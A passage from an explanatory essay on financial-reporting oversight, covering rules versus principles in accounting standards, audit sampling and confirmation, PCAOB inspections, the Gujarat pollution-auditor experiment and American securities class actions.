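The fear of lawsuits over judgments may be exaggerated. Fair-value accounting often relies on a company's own estimates, yet *Fair Value Accounting Standards and Securities Litigation*, by Ashraf, Donelson and colleagues, found that its litigation risk is relatively low. Auditors charged lower fees to companies that relied more on principles, according to both *Principles-based accounting standards and audit outcomes* (Cho and Krishnan, 2023) and *The Relationship between Principles-based Accounting Rules and Audit Fees* (Wan, Drum and Liu, 2022). That does not prove that principles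 lower audit fees, since companies with simpler businesses may also rely less on the most detailed standards.

### The SEC staff's middle course

After Enron, Congress told SEC staff to study whether the United States should move to principles-based accounting standards. In July 2003 the staff recommended "objectives-oriented" standards. Each would state its purpose and give enough guidance for companies to apply it consistently, with few exceptions and no percentage tests. The staff rejected "principles-only" standards, which give little guidance, because companies would report similar transactions differently and enforcers would struggle to prove a breach.

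They also argued that the comparability that bright lines provide is often "illusory". Their example was an old standard on mergers. A company that acquired 90% of another by exchanging shares could combine the two sets of accounts at their existing values if it met eleven other conditions. A company that acquired 89% had to record the purchase at the price it paid. The accounts could therefore look very different even though the two deals were almost the same.

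The staff conceded that the size of the benefits was extremely hard to assess. They also said the benefits would be lower, and the costs higher, without the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's other reforms, such as closer oversight of auditors.

Schantl and Wagenhofer compare rules and principles in a mathematical model. Two kinds of project each cost 1. The riskier kind pays 2 if it succeeds, so it is worth funding if its chance of success is at least 50%. The safer kind pays 1.5, so its chance must be at least 67%. A rule with a single cutoff of 60% would reject a risky project with a 55% chance, which returns 1.10 on average, and accept a safe one with a 62% chance, which returns 0.93. A principle can allow the right cutoff for each kind, but the enforcer then has to find out which kind of project a company has. That takes more work, so a limited enforcement budget deters less misreporting.

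Suppose a company gains 10 by misreporting and the penalty is 30. If an enforcer can prove half of all breaches of a rule, the average penalty is 15, which is more than the company gains. If it can prove only a fifth of breaches of a principle, the average penalty is 6, which is too low to deter misreporting. Doubling the penalty to 60 raises that average to 12, which is enough. In the model, principles are unworkable when penalties are low but better than rules when penalties are high. However, if investigators make mistakes, very high penalties can do harm by punishing companies that complied.

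Principles are therefore better than detailed rules only where auditors and enforcers will challenge a company's judgment and can win. The auditors in the 2002 survey often did not. A country whose enforcer is too weak to apply a good principle may do better with a crude rule that it can apply.

### Signs that companies are gaming a line

A supervisor who keeps fixed thresholds can look for values clustered just short of them, as European companies were below the size limits. Suppose 30 leases in a sample have present values between 80% and 85% of the asset's value, 75 between 85% and 90%, 4 between 90% and 95%, and 28 between 95% and 100%. Ordinary business is unlikely to produce a jump just below 90% and a drop just above it. The supervisor will see this pattern only if companies must file the percentage, because a statement that a lease passed the test doesn't show how close it came to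 the threshold.

Some transactions appear just before a reporting date and reverse soon after. In late 1999, Enron sold interests in seven assets near the ends of quarters and later bought five of them back. Lehman did not follow its internal guideline that month-end use of Repo 105 should not exceed 120% of the daily average. Publishing daily averages beside the closing balance would expose a spike at the reporting date.

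Companies may also pay extra to structure a transaction in a way that brings them no business benefit. Repo 105 cost Lehman more than an ordinary repo with the same bonds and much the same lenders. In February 2008 one of its executives asked a colleague for another $2 billion of reductions, through Repo 105 or outright sales, and wrote, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it." A supervisor can ask what cheaper alternative the company turned down and why. It can also ask whether other advisers refused to approve the transaction, and whether the company moved it to another country to find one who would.

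## Having the accounts audited

Neither rules nor principles have much effect unless somebody checks how a company applied them. The first outsider to check an American public company is an accounting firm that the company itself chooses and pays.

### From taking the client to testing its controls

An audit firm first decides whether to accept the client. It asks the previous auditor about any disputes with management or doubts about the managers' honesty, and makes sure no one on its team owns shares in the company. It then works out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. Revenue is usually one of the likeliest places, because managers have targets to meet and a sale recorded a week early can be hard to spot.

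The auditor also has to decide how large an error must be to matter. Many auditors start from 5% of pre-tax profit, which is $2 million for a company earning $40 million. They set a lower limit, perhaps $1.5 million, for testing individual accounts, because several small errors could add up to more than $2 million. SEC staff warned in 1999 against relying on a percentage alone, since an error below the threshold could still turn a loss into a profit.

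Next come the company's *internal controls*, its own procedures for preventing and catching errors. The company's software might, for example, refuse to record a sale until it finds a matching shipping record. If the auditor tests this control and it works, the auditor can examine fewer sales directly. Textbooks express the trade-off as

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

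Suppose the auditor will accept a 5% chance that a material error gets through. It thinks there is a 50% chance of such an error arising in the sales records and a 40% chance that the company's controls would miss it. Together these give a 20% chance that an error gets past the controls, so the auditor's own tests can have up to a 25% chance of missing it (25% of 20% is 5%). If the controls catch nothing, the tests can have only a 10% chance of missing it. The percentages are judgments, and multiplying them understates the risk when the managers who run the controls are also falsifying the records.

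### How many records to check

No auditor can examine millions of sales, so auditors test a sample. Suppose a fraction *p* of the records are wrong and the auditor picks *n* of them at random. Each has a chance of 1 − *p* of being right, so the chance that the whole sample is clean is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%, the auditor needs a clean sample of *n* records, with *n* large enough that 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, so 59 clean records are enough. Here, 95% confidence means that if at least one record in twenty were wrong, a sample of 59 would be clean less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the records are good.

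| Accepted chance of a clean sample from bad records | Clean records needed to rule out a 5% error rate | To rule out a 1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 28 | 138 |
| 10% | 45 | 230 |
| 5% | 59 | 299 |

An auditor needs practically the same sample size for 10,000 records as for 10 million, which makes it feasible to audit a huge company. Allowing for even one error in the sample while still reaching 95% confidence requires a considerably larger sample, of 93 records, than allowing for none.

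The formula works only if the auditor picks records at random and recognizes any error in them. It also counts records instead of dollars. Finding 59 correct invoices for $100 gives little evidence about one for $5 million, so auditors usually test the largest items separately or give each dollar an equal chance of selection. A sample of recorded debts also cannot reveal a debt that the company never recorded.

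Large firms still get this wrong. In its *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which checks auditors' work, found that a Deloitte team had used too small a sample to test revenue at one unit of a consumer-goods company. The team had also not tested any controls over the prices used to record some of the revenue.

### Asking people outside the company

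If managers forge both the invoices and the shipping records, all 59 pairs will match. Much of an audit's strength therefore comes from *confirmation*, in which the auditor asks a bank how much money the company has there, or asks customers how much they owe. The auditor must send the requests and receive the replies itself, because a company that handles the letters can forge those too. Auditors also watch staff count the inventory. These checks aren't foolproof, but to pass them a dishonest manager needs an accomplice outside the company or real goods in the warehouse.

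American auditors did not always have to do these things. In 1938 the treasurer of McKesson & Robbins, a large drug company, became suspicious of its crude-drug business, which reported profits but never seemed to produce cash. The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was actually Philip Musica, a twice-convicted swindler who, with his brothers, had invented the business's customers, warehouses and paperwork. Of the $87 million in assets reported for 1937, about $10 million of inventory and $9 million of customer debts did not exist. Price Waterhouse had audited the accounts for years without inspecting the inventory or writing to the customers, and usual practice then required neither. The accountants' institute made both steps standard in 1939.

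The collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company, showed in 2020 that a confirmation is only as reliable as its source. Wirecard claimed to have €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its total assets, in accounts that a trustee managed at two banks in the Philippines. When its auditor, EY, pressed for proof that June, the banks said the documents were false and Wirecard was not their client. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days. The *Financial Times* reported that in earlier years, when the money was supposedly in Singapore, EY had relied on papers from the trustee and from Wirecard without asking the bank directly. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

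### The opinion, and who pays for it

An audit ends with one of four outcomes. A clean, or unqualified, opinion states that the accounts are fair in all material respects. A qualified opinion makes an exception for a particular matter. An adverse opinion states that the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor that could not get enough evidence disclaims any opinion. The SEC generally refuses to accept annual accounts without a clean opinion, so a disagreement usually ends with the company changing its figures, the auditor conceding, or the two ending their relationship.

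This gives the auditor considerable power, but an auditor that uses it can lose the client. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. The inquiry for Enron's board found that $5.7 million of Andersen's fees over the years had been for advice on the Chewco partnership and similar deals, which Andersen then had to audit. In early 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Soon afterward, when Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting specialist who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen took him off Enron matters.

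Andersen's worldwide revenue was about $9 billion, and Enron accounted for less than 1% of it. Economists have long argued that a large audit firm would be foolish to risk its reputation for one client, and the risk was a bad one for Andersen as a whole. But the partner in charge of a large account can lose most of his own business if the client leaves, whereas he shares the damage from false accounts with the other partners. In June 2002, after Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents, a Houston jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August, and the Supreme Court's decision to overturn the conviction in 2005 came too late to save it.

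### The 2002 reforms

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, after another Andersen client, WorldCom, revealed an even larger accounting fraud. Until then the profession had largely policed itself, with firms reviewing one another's work. The Act created the PCAOB, a nonprofit corporation under SEC supervision, to write auditing standards and to inspect and discipline firms that audit public companies.

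The Act barred auditors from selling their audit clients several other services, including bookkeeping, valuations and the design of financial software, though they could still give tax advice with permission. The lead partner on an audit had to hand over to a colleague after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than management, had to hire the auditor, set its pay and oversee its work. Section 404 required managers to report each year on whether their internal controls worked, and the auditor to give its own opinion on them. Executives also had to certify the accounts personally.

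The company still paid for the audit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) point out in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that three former SEC chairmen had testified in favor of making companies change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not require it. They knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives. An independent committee is a better client than the manager whose figures are being audited, but its members are still directors of the company and may not welcome bad news either.

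Most of the complaints concerned section 404. The SEC had predicted an average annual cost of $91,000 per company, not counting the auditor's part. An association of financial executives then surveyed 217 mostly large companies and found that the total first-year cost averaged $4.4 million. Regulators loosened the requirements in 2007, and an SEC survey found that the average cost fell from $2.9 million to $2.3 million. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares from the auditor's opinion on controls.

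Companies below that $75 million line did not have to comply with section 404 at first, so a 2010 study by Peter Iliev could estimate the effects of compliance by comparing companies just above and below it. Compliance nearly doubled audit fees and made reported earnings more conservative, but on balance reduced the small companies' market value. A 2009 study by Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues found that investors demanded a higher return from companies that reported weak controls, and a lower one once an auditor confirmed the problems were fixed. So investors do seem to learn something from the reports, although a company that repairs its controls may be improving in other ways too. Leuz and Wysocki note that it is generally hard in such research to separate the quality of a company's reporting from the state of its business.

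The best evidence for inspections comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Phillip Lamoreaux found in 2016 that auditors the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail, and to report weak controls, than auditors it could not inspect.

### What the inspectors find

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit at least 100 public companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. The PCAOB's best-known figure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning the auditor issued its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) reports the following rates for the six largest firms.

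| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Center for Audit Quality (2026), an industry body, puts the average share of audits with problems at 13% for all 312 audits in 2025. Other inspections found higher rates. Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025) reports that inspectors found problems in about half of the audits they examined at eight mid-sized firms in 2024. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports problems in 66% of the brokerage firm audits that inspectors selected in 2025.

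The accounts may be correct even when the audit is deficient. Inspectors often cannot tell whether they are, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public filings but not its books. They also choose most audits because they look risky, and the PCAOB warns that the results are not a representative sample and may not be comparable between years. At Deloitte, 48 of the 64 audits inspected in 2025 were risk-based choices and 12 were random. All three deficient audits were risk-based choices. By the sampling formula, though, 12 clean random audits are consistent with a deficiency rate as high as 22% across the firm, because at that rate there would still be about a 5% chance (0.78¹²) of finding no deficiencies in 12 audits.

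The four largest firms' combined rate fell from 20% to 8% in one year. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000, and calculates that the earlier trend would have led to 14% or 17%. The post suggests that the regulator had become more lenient. The SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget, by 9.4% for 2026 according to Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*. The four reports were also dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. This could mean that some firms had persuaded the board to remove findings from the drafts.

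The post describes this as speculation, and the law keeps disputes over draft findings secret. Rates were already falling before the new board arrived. EY told Ho and Flook that its result came from investing $1 billion in technology and staff. At Deloitte, at least, the share of audits picked at random was almost the same in 2024, so inspectors did not switch to easier audits that way. A year earlier the PCAOB had published a staff study explaining the improvement, but this time it published none.

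### A reviewer the firm would have paid

In 2024 the PCAOB adopted QC 1000, a standard on how audit firms control the quality of their work. Firms auditing more than 100 public companies would have needed at least one independent outsider to review how they judged their own quality-control systems. The board later postponed the standard's effective date by a year, to December 15, 2026 (PCAOB, 2025). In September 2026, under new leadership, it dropped the outside-reviewer requirement (PCAOB, 2026). It also stopped requiring firms to look for similar faults in other audits after finding a minor one, and cut the time they must keep quality-control records from seven years to five. The SEC approved the changes on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

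Audit firms had complained that they could not find qualified reviewers. Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* summarizes a different argument from the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor. The firm would choose, pay and possibly remove the reviewer, who might therefore avoid challenging the firm in order to keep the job. A reliable safeguard would need someone else to control appointment and pay, which Logothetis thought would be hard to arrange for private firms.

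His argument also applies to the audit itself, because companies choose and pay their auditors. Members of the PCAOB's investor advisory group wanted to keep the reviewer, and argued that the board had overstated the cost by using directors' pay at very large companies as a guide. George Botic, the only member left from the old board, voted for the changes but regretted dropping the reviewer. He doubted that cost was a serious problem for the five firms that audit more than 500 companies each.

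The board still plans to rely more on firms' quality-control systems. It said in September that the amended standard would be a foundation for inspections focused on those systems. In November it approved a strategy for 2026 to 2030 and a 2027 budget of $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The public will learn little about weaknesses in the systems, because the law keeps the PCAOB's criticisms secret unless a firm fails to address them within a year.

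### An experiment in Gujarat

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when someone other than the audited company appoints and pays the auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. An auditor could not serve a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose its license for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

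The study covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

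The researchers also ran backchecks at some factories under the old system. Auditors there reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, 150 milligrams per cubic meter, but 59% of the backcheck readings exceeded it. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that held only 19% of the backcheck readings. If the factories had been aiming just below the limit, the backcheck readings would have clustered there too.

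Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 29 percentage points more readings within the limits than the backchecks found. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more violations where they were assigned and paid centrally, so better auditors cannot explain the difference. Auditors under the new system still reported too many particle readings just below the limit, so some false reporting continued.

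Six months after the last audits, pollution at the factories under the new system was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower. Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest factories, which the regulator punishes most heavily, made most of the reductions, so the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. Capping a few extreme readings under the old system shrinks the estimated average reduction by a third to a half.

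Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the pay had an effect of its own. They think the parts depend on each other. Higher pay without backchecks could simply enrich a dishonest auditor, and backchecks without random assignment would leave auditors wanting a reputation for leniency.

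The experiment is strong evidence that who pays affects what auditors report, but accounts are harder to backcheck than factory emissions. A second auditor could easily confirm a bank balance, but would find it harder to show that the first had been wrong about the value of an unfinished drug or the losses on next year's loans. Central assignment would also prevent a company from choosing an auditor that knows its industry. The regulator in Gujarat was also prepared to act, and had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the factories in the year before the study.

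### What a clean opinion promises

In a clean opinion, the auditor gives *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. Many people take it to mean more, that the company is sound and its managers are honest. Lehman Brothers received a clean opinion in January 2008 and failed that September. Since the 1970s, people have called the difference between what the public expects and what auditors deliver the *expectations gap*, but the argument over auditors' duties is older. In 1896 an English judge held that an auditor was "a watchdog, but not a bloodhound", and so could trust a manager's inventory figures if nothing looked suspicious.

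The accounting researcher Brenda Porter in 1993 divided the gap between what people expect of auditors and what auditors deliver into three parts. People expect some things that no audit could deliver at an affordable price, such as catching every theft by an employee. They also expect things that auditing standards could reasonably require but don't. Counting inventory was one of these before 1939. And they expect auditors to meet the existing standards, which Deloitte failed to do when it tested too few sales. Explaining audits better helps only with the first part, while the second needs stricter standards and the third needs inspectors.

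Auditors' own standards require them to plan the audit to find material fraud, so they cannot call it unreasonable for others to expect this. Yet they uncover only a minority of the corporate frauds that come to light. Since 2019 the PCAOB has required auditors of large companies to describe the most difficult judgments in each audit. Readers can now learn, for instance, that the auditor found it hard to judge the value of an acquired business, but they usually cannot learn how close the auditor came to refusing a clean opinion.

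## Letting investors sue over false statements

An auditor can stop a false figure before a company publishes it. If the figure is published and investors lose money, they can sue, and American law gives them two main claims. Section 11 of the 1933 Act is easier to prove but covers only registration statements. Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under the 1934 Act, covers almost anything a company tells the market, but investors must prove that the defendant meant to deceive them or was reckless about the truth.

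### Two claims with different burdens

Under section 11, a buyer has to show that the registration statement contained a material error or left out a material fact that it should have included. He doesn't have to show that the company knew about it or, usually, that he read the document. The company has almost no defense, since only the other defendants can plead reasonable care.

Suppose an investor paid the offering price of $20 a share and sold at $12 before suing. He can claim $8 a share, unless the defendants prove that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall. If they prove that $5 of it came from a slump in the whole market, he gets $3 a share. The D&O Diary's *SpaceX's IPO Filing and the Expanding Use of Litigation Deterrence Provisions* (2026) ranks suits over initial public offerings among the most severe legal risks that public companies' directors and officers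 face.

Congress never wrote a right to sue into the part of the 1934 Act behind Rule 10b-5. Judges inferred one, and they ask more of investors who use it. In the Supreme Court's *Halliburton Co. v. Erica P. John Fund, Inc.* (2014), Chief Justice John Roberts listed six things an investor must prove:

1. The defendant made a material misstatement or a misleading omission.
2. The defendant acted with *scienter*, meaning an intent to deceive or, in the lower courts, serious recklessness.
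3. The falsehood had a connection with the purchase or sale of a security.
4. The investor relied on it.
5. The investor lost money.
6. The falsehood caused the loss.

| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | The registration statement | Almost any public statement, including reports, press releases and interviews |
| Who can sue | Buyers of shares issued under that registration statement | Anyone who bought or sold because of the falsehood |
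| State of mind | Irrelevant for the company | Intent or recklessness |
| Missing facts | Covered if the form required them | Covered only if they make another statement misleading |
| Cause of the loss | Defendant must disprove | Investor must prove |

### How a market price makes a class action possible

Few shareholders lose enough to justify the cost of suing for fraud on their own. In a *class action*, one investor sues on behalf of everyone in the same position, but a federal court will allow this only if the questions they share outweigh the questions particular to each of them. The need to prove reliance seemed to rule out class actions, because if 50,000 shareholders each had to testify that they had read a press release and bought shares because of it, the court would have to conduct 50,000 separate inquiries.

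The Supreme Court removed the obstacle in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the case about denied merger talks. Most of the former shareholders who sued could not have proved that they had seen the denials. The Court reasoned that professional investors read what companies announce, so public statements affect the share price. It concluded that anyone who trades at that price relies indirectly on those statements.

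Courts therefore presume reliance if the falsehood was public and material, the shares traded in an efficient market, and the investor traded after the falsehood but before the truth came out. A defendant can rebut the presumption. Basic, for instance, could have tried to show that the main dealers in its shares already knew about the talks, so the denials never moved the price, or that a particular shareholder disbelieved the denials and sold for an unrelated reason.

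Open Casebook, a collection of law-school texts, describes this theory as the foundation of most securities fraud class actions. Four justices endorsed it, two dissented on this point, and three took no part in the case.

### What an inflated price costs

Suppose a company falsely claims that a new factory is running at full capacity. Its shares trade at $20 instead of $18, and investors buy 100 million of them before the truth comes out. They have overpaid by

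100 million × $2 = $200 million.

Nobody can observe the $18 price directly, so experts estimate it from how far the shares fall on the day the company admits the truth. If they fall $3 that day, and the fall in similar companies' shares accounts for $1 of that, the estimated inflation is $2.

The $200 million is too high if some buyers resold their shares before the price fell. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying an inflated price is not in itself a loss, because the buyer can resell the share at the inflated price. If the holders of 30 million of those shares had done so, claims on only 70 million would remain, worth $140 million.

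The two sides then settle, usually for a small fraction of the claim. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* (2026) puts the median settlement of Rule 10b-5 cases at 6.3% of estimated damages in 2025 and 5.4% in the first half of 2026. At 6.3%, the $140 million claim brings in $8.8 million. If the lawyers take a quarter, $6.6 million is left, or about 9 cents a share. An investor who lost $1,000 on 500 shares gets $47, or more if some other investors don't file claims.

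These percentages make the suits look less effective than they are. The estimated damages follow the methods that investors' experts use, and Cornerstone warns that they do not represent actual losses. Some of the cases were also weak. But even a strong case seldom recovers everything investors lost.

The suit is possible because the market price measures everyone's loss in the same way, and brokers' records show who bought and when. Lawyers will advance the costs because they take their fee from the recovery. Without a market price, such a suit is much harder to bring. An investor in a private company cannot use Basic's presumption and has to prove what he was told and what he did about it. Villagers downstream of a Gujarat factory whose pollution report was false would have an even harder time, because they have no market price to measure their harm, and the harm would differ from one household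 to the next.

### How Congress and the courts narrowed the suits

By the 1990s companies complained that lawyers sued whenever a share price dropped, hoping the company would settle because that cost less than fighting the suit. Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, passed over President Clinton's veto. Investors must now identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and state facts that create a "strong inference" that the defendant acted with the required state of mind. They generally cannot demand the company's documents until a judge rules that their complaint meets this standard. They therefore need facts about what executives were thinking before they can read the executives' emails, so their lawyers look for former employees who will talk.

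The Act also protects forecasts. A company that predicts 20% growth and misses is generally safe if it labeled the prediction as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without the warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The protection does not cover initial public offerings or financial statements.

In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court held that an inference is strong only if a judge, comparing the guilty explanation with the innocent ones, finds the guilty one at least as convincing. Suppose a company ships far too many goods to distributors just before a quarter ends. If fraud explains this as convincingly as an honest misjudgment of demand does, the case goes ahead. According to *Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta* (2008), an article on the politics of these suits, the ruling was as generous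 to investors as the 1995 Act's wording allowed.

Halliburton, an oil-services company, asked the Court in 2014 to abolish the presumption of reliance. It argued that economists no longer believed markets were efficient, and that bargain hunters buy a share because they think its price is wrong. Roberts replied that Basic rested only on the modest premise that public statements generally affect prices. He added that bargain hunters expect the price to reflect the truth eventually, since otherwise they could not profit. The Court kept the presumption but let companies try to show, before a judge approves the class, that the falsehood had not moved the price. Making this argument early helps companies because few cases survive without a class.

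Lower courts have kept making it harder for investors to get a class approved. In July 2026 a federal appeals court undid the approval of a class suing Boeing. According to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), the judges objected that the investors' expert had listed possible ways to measure damages without explaining how he would calculate how much the price was inflated on any given day.

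Courts have also narrowed section 11. Slack, a maker of workplace messaging software, listed its existing shares in 2019 without selling new ones. It registered 118 million of them, and early holders could sell another 165 million without registration. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares and could not tell whether they were registered. In *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held unanimously that a section 11 claim requires shares traceable to the faulty registration statement. Showing that shares are probably traceable is unlikely to be enough, since in 2005 a federal appeals court ruled against a buyer even though 99.85% of the shares then trading came from the offering.

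In an ordinary public offering, insiders usually promise not to sell for about six months, so early buyers can trace their shares. A company can largely avoid section 11 by letting unregistered shares trade from the first day, and it seems strange that companies have that choice. In March 2026 an appeals court applied the Slack rule against Barclays investors who received their securities through a reverse split, in which a company replaces several old shares with one new one.

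*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) may be the most important case for anyone designing a duty to report. Macquarie's tanks stored high-sulfur fuel oil, among other things. A United Nations agency had set a limit on sulfur in ship fuel starting in 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss it in its filings. In February 2018 Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell about 41%. Investors argued that SEC rules had required it to disclose the threat from this limit. The Court held, again unanimously, that a *pure omission* cannot support a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule that covers false statements, even if the law required the disclosure.

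Investors can still sue over a half-truth. A company misleads them if it announces that it renewed its biggest contract but doesn't say that the customer halved its order. If it never mentions the contract, they cannot sue under that part of the rule, although the SEC can still act. Private suits are therefore a much better check on what companies say in their periodic reports than on what they leave out entirely.

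### Who gets sued now

Investors still sue often. Cornerstone counted 207 new class actions in 2025 and 121 in the first half of 2026. At the 2026 pace, about 4.4% of the companies on the two main American exchanges would be sued in a year. Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026) gives another firm's count of 118 federal suits for the same half-year.

| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
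|---|---|---|
| New class actions | 207 | 121 |
| of which under the 1933 Act | 24 | 11 |
| Settlements | 73 | 39 |
| Total paid | $3.1 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Median settlement | $17.6 million | $20.0 million |

Of the 36 Rule 10b-5 cases that settled in the first half of 2026, only 13 alleged breaches of GAAP and only three involved corrected accounts. None named the auditor as a defendant. In 1994, the Supreme Court made auditors harder to sue by ruling that investors cannot use Rule 10b-5 against someone who merely helped with a fraud.

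Trials are rare. Three cases reached a jury verdict in the first half of 2026, the first year since 2009 with more than one. Investors won one of them, against Elon Musk over statements about fake accounts on Twitter.

### Shareholders paying shareholders

The main objection to these suits is that the wrong people pay. Coffee (2006) argues in *Reforming the Securities Class Action* that damages against a company fall on its shareholders, who are largely the same people the suit is supposed to compensate.

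Suppose a pension fund owns 1% of the factory company and made 1% of the purchases that count toward damages. The company pays the $8.8 million settlement, which costs the fund $88,000 through its shares. The fund receives only $66,000 back, because the lawyers take $22,000. If an insurer pays instead, it recovers the money through premiums from many companies, and the fund probably owns shares in those too. A fund that trades constantly will also have sold inflated shares about as often as it bought them, and it keeps the gains from those sales.

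The executives who made the false statements usually pay little. The D&O Diary's *Class Action Litigation, Professor Coffee and Judge Rakoff* (2015) explains that settlements with individuals typically stay within the limits of the insurance the company bought them, while the larger sums come from the company. Coffee concluded that insiders, insurers and lawyers benefit from this arrangement but investors do not.

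I would not extend the objection to every case.

Someone who put her savings into this one company and sold after the fall is on only one side of the transfer, so she gets real compensation. Payments under Section 11 are also less circular when the company itself sold the overpriced shares, because it is returning some of the buyers' money. Coffee criticized suits over trading between investors, but he did not want to end them. He wanted to move the penalties from companies to the people at fault, partly by changing how settlements, insurance and lawyers' fees work.

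Ending class actions might make the transfer less fair. Webber (2014), in *Shareholder Litigation Without Class Actions and The "Semi-Circularity Problem"*, considers what would happen without them. Large institutions could still afford to sue alone, and small shareholders would help pay for the institutions' settlements through the company while receiving nothing themselves.

### Whether the suits deter

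If compensation is mostly circular, the case for the suits rests on deterrence and the SEC's limits. Labaton's *SpaceX's IPO Asks Investors to Surrender More Than They Realize* compares $3.7 billion from class settlements in 2024 with $345 million that SEC enforcement recovered for investors. Labaton is a law firm that brings such suits, and the comparison leaves out the SEC's power to bar people from running public companies. But the SEC also lost about 16% of its staff in less than a year, according to a dissenting SEC statement on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

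Deterrence is hard to measure because companies that face more suits differ in other ways from companies that face fewer. Court rulings help when they change the risk of a suit for only some companies. In July 1999, in a case against the computer maker Silicon Graphics, the federal appeals court for nine western states read the 1995 Act more strictly than other courts did, which made it harder for investors to sue. A 2018 study by Justin Hopkins found that misreporting then rose among companies in those states compared with companies elsewhere. This is the most direct evidence that suits deter misreporting, but the internet boom may explain part of the rise, since it was at its height in 1999 and the region includes Silicon Valley.

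Joel Houston and three colleagues used legal changes, including the same ruling, to study how the risk of a lawsuit affects what managers disclose voluntarily. They reported in 2019 that companies issued fewer earnings forecasts when the risk fell and more when it rose. This is some evidence against the claim that fear of lawsuits keeps managers silent.

Share prices give less support to the idea that investors benefit from being able to sue. In March 2010 the Supreme Court signaled that it would stop investors from bringing American fraud claims over shares bought on foreign exchanges, and it did so that June in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*. Amir Licht and colleagues found in a 2018 study that the shares of foreign companies listed in the United States rose or barely moved after the March signal. Investors may have thought the right to sue was worth little, or that its benefits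 roughly matched its costs.

### Arbitration clauses

A company could avoid class actions if its charter or bylaws required each shareholder to take claims to a private arbitrator. For decades the SEC prevented this without a formal rule. Companies going public normally ask the agency to declare their registration statement effective on a chosen day, and the staff would refuse if the documents contained such a clause. The investment firm Carlyle dropped one from its 2012 offering for this reason, according to Chief Investment Officer's *SEC's Arbitration Shift Still Sparks Fears Over US Stock Valuations*.

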